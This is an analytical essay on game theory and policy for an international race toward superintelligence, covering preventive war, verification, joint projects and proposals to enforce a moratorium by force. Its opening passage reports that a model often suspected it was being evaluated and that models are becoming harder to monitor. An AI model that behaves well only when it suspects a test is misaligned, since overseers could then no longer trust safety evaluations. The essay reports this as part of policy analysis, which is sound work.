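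In one alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. This makes its good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, although it does not prove that it would have behaved worse. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a safety case that both governments accepted this year might not hold for next year's models.

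Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must report risks and incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check their work; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These would help the adviser if there were a way to verify the first. None would stop a country from building a superintelligence it could control.

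### A joint project

Rivals could also build advanced AI together, or let an international body supervise the work. Engineers from each country would see the training code, the test results and any accidents as they happened, so neither government would have to rely on reports. Both governments would have less reason to hurry, provided that no one was running a secret project elsewhere.

But a joint project could lose control of its own system. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as an alternative to a halt because nobody, including an international body, would know how to align a superintelligence. Working together also would not prevent one partner from stealing the model and using it alone. A joint American and Chinese project has been proposed but does not exist.

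### Why proof of control can make restraint harder

Suppose a leading state is racing alone with a 70 per cent chance of losing control, and then the science improves and its engineers show convincingly that they have cut this to 10 per cent. In the illustrative scores used earlier, lost control is worth 0 to everyone, so the value to a rival of waiting is its score for being ruled multiplied by the chance that the leader keeps control.

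| Payoff | 70% chance of lost control | 10% chance of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, for a rival that scores being ruled at 50 | 15 | 45 |
| Waiting, for a rival that scores being ruled at 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Waiting, for a rival that scores being ruled at −50 | −15 | −45 |
| Racing alone, for the leader | 30 | 90 |
| Mutual restraint, for either state | 60 | 60 |

The rival that scores being ruled at 50 may do so because it trusts the leader's pledges or its own nuclear weapons. If war is worth 20 to it, as in the earlier example, it would have attacked before the proof but will now wait, as the adviser hoped. But the proof has also raised the leader's payoff from racing alone from 30 to 90, well above the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, so the leader no longer has a selfish reason to accept an agreement.

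A rival that scores being ruled at 10 gains little from the proof and would still prefer war. The proof makes matters worse for a government that believes "Better dead than Red", because an accident was its best hope of escaping foreign rule. If that government scored war at −30, it would wait while the leader's project looked likely to fail and attack once the project looked safe. A leader with good evidence of control would therefore want to show it to a rival that feared an accident and hide it from one that feared defeat, but the leader might not know which kind of rival it faced.

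Smaller safety improvements can also weaken restraint. With the original scores, a state facing a 70 per cent chance of lost control will hold back if it is at least 31 per cent sure that its rival will too. If researchers reduce that chance to 45 per cent, the state still prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but it needs to be 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Sharing the safety methods would not solve this, because both governments would then find racing more attractive.

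A verified halt avoids the problem because it leaves no superintelligence to fear, obedient or not. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty mainly to prevent lost control, but they note that it would also prevent extreme concentrations of power, so people who do not worry about misalignment might support it. The United States would have to give up its lead, and the halt would have to extend beyond the two main rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up with today's most advanced models in perhaps a couple of years. A minister who feared only Beijing or Washington might tolerate that, but the adviser would not.

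The halt also depends more on its inspectors as AI becomes easier to control. Suppose inspectors might catch a secret project early, and the rival would then join the race, leaving the cheat with the payoff for a joint race. If the chance of lost control is 70 per cent, racing alone is unattractive even without inspectors. If it is 30 per cent, inspectors need about a 32 per cent chance of catching the project to deter cheating, and if it is 10 per cent, they need a 74 per cent chance.

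This affects how a halt could end. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed halt in place until researchers had built up a record over years of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The adviser could then accept a restart, but the minister would face a rival with a very good chance of building an obedient superintelligence. According to the draft, leaders might also insist on safeguards against concentrated power and international instability, and on a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Those conditions would matter more to the minister than proof of safety.

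## Preventive war from fear of rival dominance

A government that fears foreign rule, and trusts neither its rival's promises nor the inspectors, can still attack the rival's project before it is finished. Since war would hurt both countries, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have studied for thirty years why states sometimes fail to reach one, and one of their main explanations fits a race for superintelligence well.

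### Why a bargain may fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions rational states could find a settlement they would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, the two could divide whatever they dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the costs of fighting. Fearon found two main reasons leaders might miss such a bargain. They may have reason to lie about what they know of their own strength or resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

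Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that scholars focused too much on hidden information as a cause of war. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to try to satisfy him. As it became surer of his aims, it concluded that it would rather fight than give him what he wanted, so better information made war more likely. Powell therefore looks at states that fully know each other's strength and aims but cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement.

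*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that before a preventive war the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the balance has shifted. In the illustrative scores used earlier, a leader that completes a superintelligence and leaves its rival alone gets 60, and the rival gets 50. Both prefer this to a war, which gives each of them 20. But once the superintelligence works, the leader can raise its own score to 100 by ruling the rival, whose score falls to 10. A rival that foresees this chooses war, even if the leader's promise is sincere today. Measures that limit the leader's ability to break its promise might ease the problem, and Patell and Guest think that even partial reassurance could be enough.

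Powell traces the danger of preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power. A weak state can appease a stronger one by conceding part of what they dispute each year. But if the weak state will be much stronger next year, it will stop making concessions then, and nothing it can concede today will make up for that.

A hypothetical example shows why the speed of a power shift matters. Two states dispute a province that yields an income of 1 a year for ten years. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, and a war would destroy a fifth of the province's value, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4. If it waits a year, it can still demand a settlement worth as much as a war would be then. If its chance of victory falls by five percentage points a year, that settlement is worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 9, or 5.4, and the rising state can make up the difference by giving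 it all of this year's income. The rising state can do the same in later years, so the two stay at peace as the declining state's chance of victory falls to 35 per cent. If the whole fall comes in the first year, next year's settlement is worth only 0.35 × 0.8 × 9, or 2.52. Even with all of this year's income, waiting brings the declining state at most 3.52, so it fights.

An intelligence recursion would be like a sudden fall in the trailing state's power. If AI changed the balance of power slowly, that state could keep demanding trade, technology or limits on weapons while it was still strong enough to threaten its rival.

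Powell describes how even a state that is not in decline may attack a rival, if deterring it indefinitely would cost more than trying once to remove the threat. A government that had to spend heavily every year to keep pace with its rival in AI, protect its missiles and monitor foreign laboratories might reason the same way.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which Rendall and colleagues cite, Dale Copeland argues that the state which starts a major war is usually the strongest military power of its day and acts because it expects a deep and irreversible decline. German leaders in 1914 had the best army in Europe and thought Russia would overtake them within a few years, though historians still argue over how much this drove them to war. Copeland adds that when there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is merely equal to its rival, because it has just one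 serious opponent to beat. This suggests that a likely attacker in an AI race would be a country with strong armed forces that suddenly finds its AI programme failing. A country weak in both AI and military power would have less hope of winning a war.

A rising state should want peace, because waiting makes it stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this, but that Germany and Japan in the Second World War don't fit the prediction. An AI leader that behaved as the models predict would avoid quarrels and keep its progress quiet until it had finished, so its rival would have to guess how much time was left.

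### What it takes to deter the leader

Suppose that war is worth 20 to each side and stops both projects, and that nobody doubts the leader can control a superintelligence. If the rival doesn't strike, it will end up ruled by the leader, an outcome worth only 10 to it. It therefore prefers war, which makes its threat to strike credible to the leader.

This holds only if the rival has fallen too far behind to catch up. With an even chance of winning the race, the rival would take part, because racing has an expected value of 55. It prefers war only when its chance of winning the race drops below one in nine. The government that believes "Better dead than Red" and scores foreign rule at −50 prefers war much sooner, once its chance drops below 47 per cent, which might mean being only slightly behind.

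A leader that holds back gets 60. Racing in secret gets it 100 if the rival never finds out and 20 if the rival discovers the project in time and attacks. At even odds, racing in secret also averages 60, so the threat of attack deters the leader only if detection is more than 50 per cent likely. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates of the chance of losing control, and compares the threat of war with the milder threat of joining the race.

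| Leader's estimate of the chance of lost control | Racing alone, undetected | Detection needed if the rival answers with war | Detection needed if the rival answers by racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 90 | 43% | 74% |
| 20% | 80 | 33% | 56% |
| 30% | 70 | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50 | None | None |

The threat of war does much to make up for poor spying when the AI seems safe. If the leader instead sees a 50 per cent chance of losing control, it has no reason to race against a restrained rival even if nobody is watching, because succeeding in secret has an average payoff of only 50.

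If war is worth only 5, perhaps because it would probably become nuclear, a rival that scores foreign rule at 10 would rather submit than strike. Its threat of war is then no longer credible, and better spying cannot change that, so a leader that thinks superintelligence is safe can race openly. The government that scores foreign rule at −50 would still strike, so the leader has to know which kind of government it faces.

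The rival must also act before the project is complete. If it has a 70 per cent chance of discovering the project and a 70 per cent chance of then striking in time, the overall chance of a timely strike is 49 per cent, and the leader will be barely willing to take that risk.

The rival's spies may also report that the leader is racing when it has kept its word. In that case, waiting would have given the rival a score of 60, and attacking reduces that to 20. A government that scores foreign rule at 10 should attack only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the leader is racing. If it scores foreign rule at −50, the threshold falls to 36 per cent.

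Suppose a government initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the leading country has a secret AI project. Its spies would detect four out of five real projects, but would also raise a false alarm one time in five when there was none. After one alarm, the chance that the project exists is 50 per cent. A calmer government would wait for more evidence and might wait too long, while a more frightened one would attack, with a 50 per cent chance that the country it attacked had been holding back.

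Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro drew a similar conclusion in an earlier paper on preventive war. Large, sudden shifts in power usually come from deliberate programmes, such as building a bomb. A rival that can see the programme clearly can deter it by threatening to attack, but war becomes likely when the rival has to guess about the programme. They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

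A state can also struggle to prove that it is able to strike. Fearon describes how Russia refused Japan's compromise offers before their 1904 war because Russian leaders believed Japan would not dare attack. Japan had much better intelligence and put its chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. But it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A state that hides code in a rival's data centre has the same problem, because the rival will remove the code as soon as anyone reveals it.

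Once an attack seems near, each side may want to strike first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful bargain can hold if the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined damage war would do to the two sides. If striking first raises a state's chance of victory from 30 to 70 per cent, a bargain can hold only if that damage equals at least 40 per cent of the value of what is at stake. Fearon finds no sign that leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, but thinks smaller first-strike advantages can make other disputes harder to settle. Fragile data centres could create such an advantage, because a state ahead in AI that expected sabotage might attack the saboteur's forces or computers first.

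### How likely leaders are to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper associated with RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war and judge its probability low in absolute terms. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash think determine this probability.

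The most important factor for AI is probably the expected shift in the balance of power. A trailing state may think it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but it may not think so if AI systems improve themselves and quickly change the military balance. The illustrative scores assume the second case, since the trailing state's only options are war and submission.

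Leaders also have to ask how well each way of stopping the rival would work. A few huge data centres make good targets, but bombs would not destroy an idea for a better algorithm. Leaders must weigh the consequences of an attack, which can range from an embarrassing leak about a cyber operation to a nuclear exchange. They must also judge whether conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over the demands it may make once it is stronger. A government that expects only hard bargaining after it loses the race has less reason to fight than one that expects conquest.

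Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They add that leaders with these beliefs might risk an attack if they thought it wouldn't start a general war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that peace may depend on whether leaders believe in powerful AI, so teaching them about it could be dangerous.

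Rendall and colleagues argue that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the risk of an AI that nobody controls. An adviser who explains to a head of government what a superintelligence could do may therefore also alarm the leader and make preventive war more likely. The effect would depend heavily on whether the briefing made clear how hard such a machine would be to control.

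Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Copeland's picture of a dominant power that fears decline. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may be able to fight with fewer losses. Suppose its new weapons raise the value of war to it from 20 to 70, while letting the rival catch up would leave it with 60. It would then attack, though without those weapons it would have let the rival catch up. A trailing country could therefore face an attack after losing the race, just as it was about to catch up.

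Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is much greater. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the rivals' best models. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect officials to grasp the stakes, because many American security analysts already do, and it would be rash to assume that Chinese analysts do not. They propose replacing unplanned attacks with MAIM's agreed warnings and limited sabotage.

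Katzke and Futerman make a more conditional argument. If a government races because it expects a decisive advantage, it has to assume that its rival expects the same, and so it must count war among the risks of racing. The overall probability of war could still be low, because leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to race for it or fight over it. The danger grows as they come to believe it is possible. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has given leaders more reason to hold the beliefs that worried Burdette and Demelash when they published their working paper in May 2025.

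Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives a good reason to doubt that war is likely. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence. If so, losing the race would shift power too little to trigger the mechanism for preventive war in his 1995 article.

But leaders may not believe their deterrent is safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Conflict might start over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

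Analysts who want to avoid a preventive war also disagree about whether to protect data centres. Clark reports that the RAND researchers suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

Both have a point. Suppose a failed strike leaves the attacker ruled by its rival and 10 points worse off than if it had submitted peacefully. If it values peaceful submission to foreign rule at 10, it will strike only when the chance of success is above 50 per cent, so moderately good defences would deter it. If it values that outcome at −50, it will strike when the chance is above 12.5 per cent. Only very strong defences would then deter it, and both governments would have a reason to attack before the defences were finished. This is a smaller version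 of the commitment problem, because the project's owner cannot credibly promise to stay vulnerable.

### Planning for strikes on China

American analysts have begun to discuss such an attack openly. Jacob Stokes, who served on the national security staff in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the US government run an exercise to explore when and how it might try to halt a Chinese AGI project. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and both have it.

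American companies lead by some months, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. To counter one, Stokes wants Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future uses "the height of recklessness".

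Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would first have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. Stokes also notes that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley. Both points make a sudden Chinese takeover less likely and weaken the case for bombing. American intelligence would also have less warning of a surprise breakthrough than of a gradual one, and a less reliable list of targets.

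Stokes includes large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the rivalry, but the proposed exercise is about stopping China's project, not America's. The report also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Either would be far less risky than an air strike. For now, the exercise would be useful mainly if it showed officials how much they would need to know before attacking. If China learned of the exercise, it might find the American threat more believable, but it would also have more reason to hide or disperse its computers.

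### Three decisions about nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building a superintelligence, so the nearest precedents concern nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test. John F. Kennedy feared what a nuclear-armed China might do in Asia, and in July 1963 he asked his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, a State Department planner argued that a Chinese bomb would have little effect on the balance of power, because the United States would remain far stronger, and that an attack might miss undiscovered sites. Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China exploded its first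 bomb on 16 October.

The variables in the RAND framework account for this decision fairly well. The expected shift in power was modest, success was doubtful, and an attack might have started a major war in Asia. The intelligence was also poor. In late August American agencies had judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, and they expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. The worst fears about a nuclear China did not come true, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. This does not prove that waiting would be safe with superintelligence, which might leave the trailing state without a deterrent.

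Israel made the opposite choice on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, feared that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and destroy Israel. Timing mattered because bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The immediate consequences for Israel were minor. All the aircraft returned, Iraq was busy fighting Iran, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the attack without imposing sanctions.

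Scholars disagree about what the raid achieved. It removed one possible source of plutonium, and Iraq still had no bomb when war and inspections ended its programme in the 1990s. But the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and was subject to inspection. After losing it, Saddam put thousands of people to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium, and foreign governments discovered its extent only after the 1991 war.

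Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, saying that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one. The United States nevertheless joined the attack on 22 June and bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Donald Trump said the American strikes had obliterated the sites, but the Pentagon later estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years.

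A two-year delay could be valuable to a government trying to catch up in AI. But the attacks on Iran also made its nuclear programme harder to monitor. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026, Iran was again in conflict with the United States and bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

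Iraq and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither could China in 1964. Both the United States and China could do so today, which makes an open attack much less attractive than these cases might suggest, and covert sabotage more attractive. Even a successful attack might leave the attacker knowing less about its rival's programme, as happened in Iraq and Iran. It would destroy the large data centres visible to satellites, but the researchers, whom satellites cannot track, could start again with their algorithms somewhere more secret.

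## Strikes against a project thought reckless

A government that expects a rival's AI project to kill everyone, including its own citizens, may prefer even a destructive war. Otherwise, a government that fears losing control of AI seems to have less reason to attack than one that fears foreign rule, because it doesn't want its rival's technology and would be content if nobody built a superintelligence. Mazarr writes that a state might fear either subjugation or a danger to humanity from a rival's superintelligence, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. The usual historical examples all involve fear of a stronger enemy, so it is hard to know how governments would react if they feared a rival's accident.

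*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but an attack that stopped the rival's project would make one less likely. A state that can attack therefore has more reason to do so the worse the catastrophe would be.

### When fear of an accident leads to war

In the illustrative scores, war is worth 20 to each side and stops both projects. A state that mainly fears lost control might score that outcome at 0 and being ruled by its rival at 50, perhaps because it trusts the rival's pledges. If the rival is racing alone and is too far ahead to catch, waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) to the state, where *p* is the chance of lost control. The state therefore attacks if it puts *p* above 60 per cent. The rival prefers racing alone to mutual restraint only if it puts *p* below 40 per cent.

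| Chance of lost control | Leader races alone | Rival waits, scoring foreign rule at 50 | Rival waits, scoring foreign rule at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 2 |

If the two governments agree about the danger, the state that scores foreign rule at 50 never has to attack. When both put the danger at 20 per cent, the leader races and the other state waits. When both put it at 80 per cent, the other state would attack if the leader raced, but the leader does not want to race.

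If national leaders disagree about the danger of AI, war becomes possible. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. Such leaders would race, because racing alone would have an expected payoff of 95. A rival that believed the odds were reversed would expect a payoff of only 2.5 from waiting, so it would attack.

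A threat could still prevent this war. A leader that puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent will hold back if it thinks the chance of a timely attack is more than one in three. But because the leader thinks the danger is small, it may not believe anyone would go to war over it.

Roussel and colleagues see signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. A higher perceived cost favours a moratorium in their model, where states can only race or pause. If states can also attack, a state whose fear grows may attack a rival that does not share it.

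The rule that agreement prevents a strike has an exception. Suppose both states are already racing, with equal chances of winning, and each scores foreign rule at 10. Each expects 55(1 − *p*) from the race, so attacking is better than racing on when *p* is above about 64 per cent, even if both agree about the danger. If they score foreign rule at 50, the race is worth 75(1 − *p*) and the threshold is about 73 per cent. They might reach this point because the danger turned out to be worse than they had thought, or because each joined the race only in response to the other. Both would prefer to stop together, which is worth 60, but a state that doubts the other will stop has a reason to attack.

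A state that scores foreign rule at 10 and has no chance of catching up will attack however dangerous the rival's project is, because waiting is never worth more than 10 to it. It might sincerely say that it attacked to prevent a catastrophe, but it would have attacked a perfectly safe project too. When a government has both fears, the fear of dominance can therefore be enough to cause a war.

Agreement about the danger is also a less reliable safeguard if losing control means extinction. If both governments score that outcome at −900, the state that scores foreign rule at 50 attacks once the danger exceeds about 3.2 per cent, while the leader keeps racing until the danger reaches 4 per cent. Between those figures, they could fight even if they agreed completely about the danger. A gap like this appears whenever both score lost control below −100.

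### Proposals to enforce a moratorium by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium and an airstrike on any rogue data centre, which could be in a country that had never joined the agreement. The proposal openly accepted the risk of war, urging governments to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. It said allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

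Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes or for violence by individuals. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) rejects both. A conventional missile would be enough to destroy a data centre, and he regards the taboo on using nuclear weapons first as a great achievement. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He argues that such attacks could not prevent extinction because other researchers and companies would carry on.

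A comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes an earlier, unscripted remark in which Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China signing a treaty to use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. He later withdrew the remark and apologised.

Yudkowsky wants force to be used only in ways people can predict and avoid, just as they can avoid prison by paying their taxes. The threat of force would have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on other continents. He gives the example of North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should explain that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would support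 the strike despite that risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the same position in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, quotes their call for a coalition to destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". On the book's website, they write that any country that understood the danger would want to join a ban. They would accept limited military action against a determined holdout, and even war if the holdout chose to escalate. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

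MIRI's draft treaty sets out rules for such attacks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a signatory with credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military action. *Article XII*, a version of the rules on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers states that have not signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government.

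A treaty probably could not make such an attack lawful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training an AI is not normally one. Yudkowsky offered Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader replied that the raid was unlawful and that they knew of no treaty permitting force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first. The reader added that governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons without signing a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor.

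### Nuclear war and uncertain odds

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own measures would cause a nuclear war. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the odds. Suppose a strike has a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people. On average, the strike would kill 200 million people. If the project had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, stopping it would save 80 million lives on average, so the strike would do more harm than good. If the chance were 10 per cent, stopping the project would save 800 million. The break-even point is 2.5 per cent, if the strike is certain to work and nobody else builds the same system.

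Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of that point. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at about 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform humans at every task. One early reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* put the risk at about 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky's measures "deranged" at that level but justified above 50 per cent.

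These figures are all judgements, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the argument for near-certain extinction unsettled. The estimates also concern AI in general, while a government considering bombing a data centre needs to know how dangerous that particular project is. If the government makes an honest mistake by a factor of ten, an attack it thought justified could be disastrous.

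A target's decision to retaliate would depend on what it thought the attacker wanted. North Korea's rulers could survive the loss of a data centre, so they would have little reason to start a nuclear war over it unless they thought the strike was the first step in an attempt to overthrow them. The coalition's promise to stop after destroying the data centre would therefore reduce the danger of nuclear war only if North Korea believed it.

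### Telling enforcement from aggression

The minister and the adviser might bomb the same buildings. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes CNAS's proposal as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first. A president could order the same strikes and say they were necessary to prevent extinction. Chinese leaders would then have to judge the real motive from American conduct.

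The best evidence of motive would be whether the United States had stopped its own project. Suppose an attacker destroys its rival's project but continues its own and wins. In the illustration, war takes away 40 points, so the attacker gets 60 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it does not. If *p* is the chance of losing control, the attack is worth 60(1 − *p*) on average. If the attacker scores foreign rule at 50 and the rival's project was equally dangerous, waiting would have been worth 50(1 − *p*). The attack is better at every *p* below 1, so fear of losing control cannot explain it. The attacker could reply that its own engineers are more careful, but its rival could make the same claim.

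An attacker that stops its own project also gives the target a reason to comply. If both sides stop, each gets 60. But if the attacker keeps racing, a target that scores foreign rule at 10 gets at most 10 by complying, and would rather fight. A government that wants only to dominate would be reluctant to close its laboratories just to make its threat more believable, because it would give up its chance to dominate. It could pretend to close them and continue in secret, so the target would need to inspect the laboratories.

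A government that applies the rule only to enemies also gives others reason to doubt its good faith, since an accident in an allied country would be just as deadly. If it would bomb a Chinese data centre but only send a letter of concern about a similar one in Britain, it probably fears something other than an accident. It need not use force against an ally that will comply when asked, but it should make the same demand and be willing to impose penalties if the ally refuses.

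The proposals meet these tests to different degrees.

| Proposal | Does the attacker stop its own project? | Does the same rule apply to allies? | Can the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes, by shutting down the data centre |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Yes, but the United States and China would judge their own conduct | Yes, by stopping the work and proving it |
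| MAIM | Partly, since it includes limits at home | Only if states agree on common red lines | Yes, if it knows where the red line is |
| CNAS's exercise | No | No, it concerns China's project | Perhaps, since diplomacy is among the options |

Under MIRI's treaty, an Executive Council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. Its first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. If an American missile hit a harmless data centre in a third country, that country might have no effective way to obtain a ruling. Including states without advanced AI projects on the council would make the treaty look less like an arrangement between two superpowers.

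Governments could also abuse the ban at home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring training runs and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an unrestricted race is more likely to produce extreme concentrations of power.

### Short deadlines and false alarms

MIRI's treaty would give a state accused of cheating five days to respond to an inquiry. That may be enough time to admit inspectors to one building, but probably not to show that no secret project exists anywhere in a large country. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis believes a recursion could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. If he is right, a government might feel unable to wait even five days.

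The rules in *Article XII* require states to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A suspected recursion would almost always seem like an emergency, so the exception might apply in most of the cases that matter.

Whether a government should attack a suspected secret project depends on how sure it is that the project exists. Suppose it scores foreign rule at 50 and lost control at 0, and thinks such a project would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping control. Waiting is then worth 10 if the project is real and 60 if it is not. Attacking is worth 20 either way, so the government should attack only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. In the earlier example of spies who were right four times out of five, one alarm raised the chance of a secret project from 20 to 50 per cent. A second, independent search would raise it to 80 per cent if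 it also produced an alarm, or return it to 20 per cent if it found nothing.

The result is very different if the government scores lost control at −900. With the same 80 per cent chance of escape, it should attack once it is just over 5 per cent sure that the project exists, so its initial suspicion of 20 per cent would be enough without any alarm. Even a search that found nothing would lower that suspicion only to about 6 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The government that believes "Better dead than Red" needed to be 36 per cent sure before attacking a project it expected to succeed. The possibility of nuclear war would make both governments more cautious, but the one that feared extinction could still be quicker to attack.

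A government that suspects cheating might also respond by racing. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. A false alarm could then restart the race even if no one launched a strike.

Yudkowsky thinks plain warnings would reduce the danger of miscalculation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British diplomacy for weakness. A commenter corrects him, pointing out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him that the British were bluffing. A clear warning may therefore still fail if a leader's advisers explain it away, and the managers of an AI project could likewise explain away a warning if they wanted to keep the project running.

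### Allies and countries without a project

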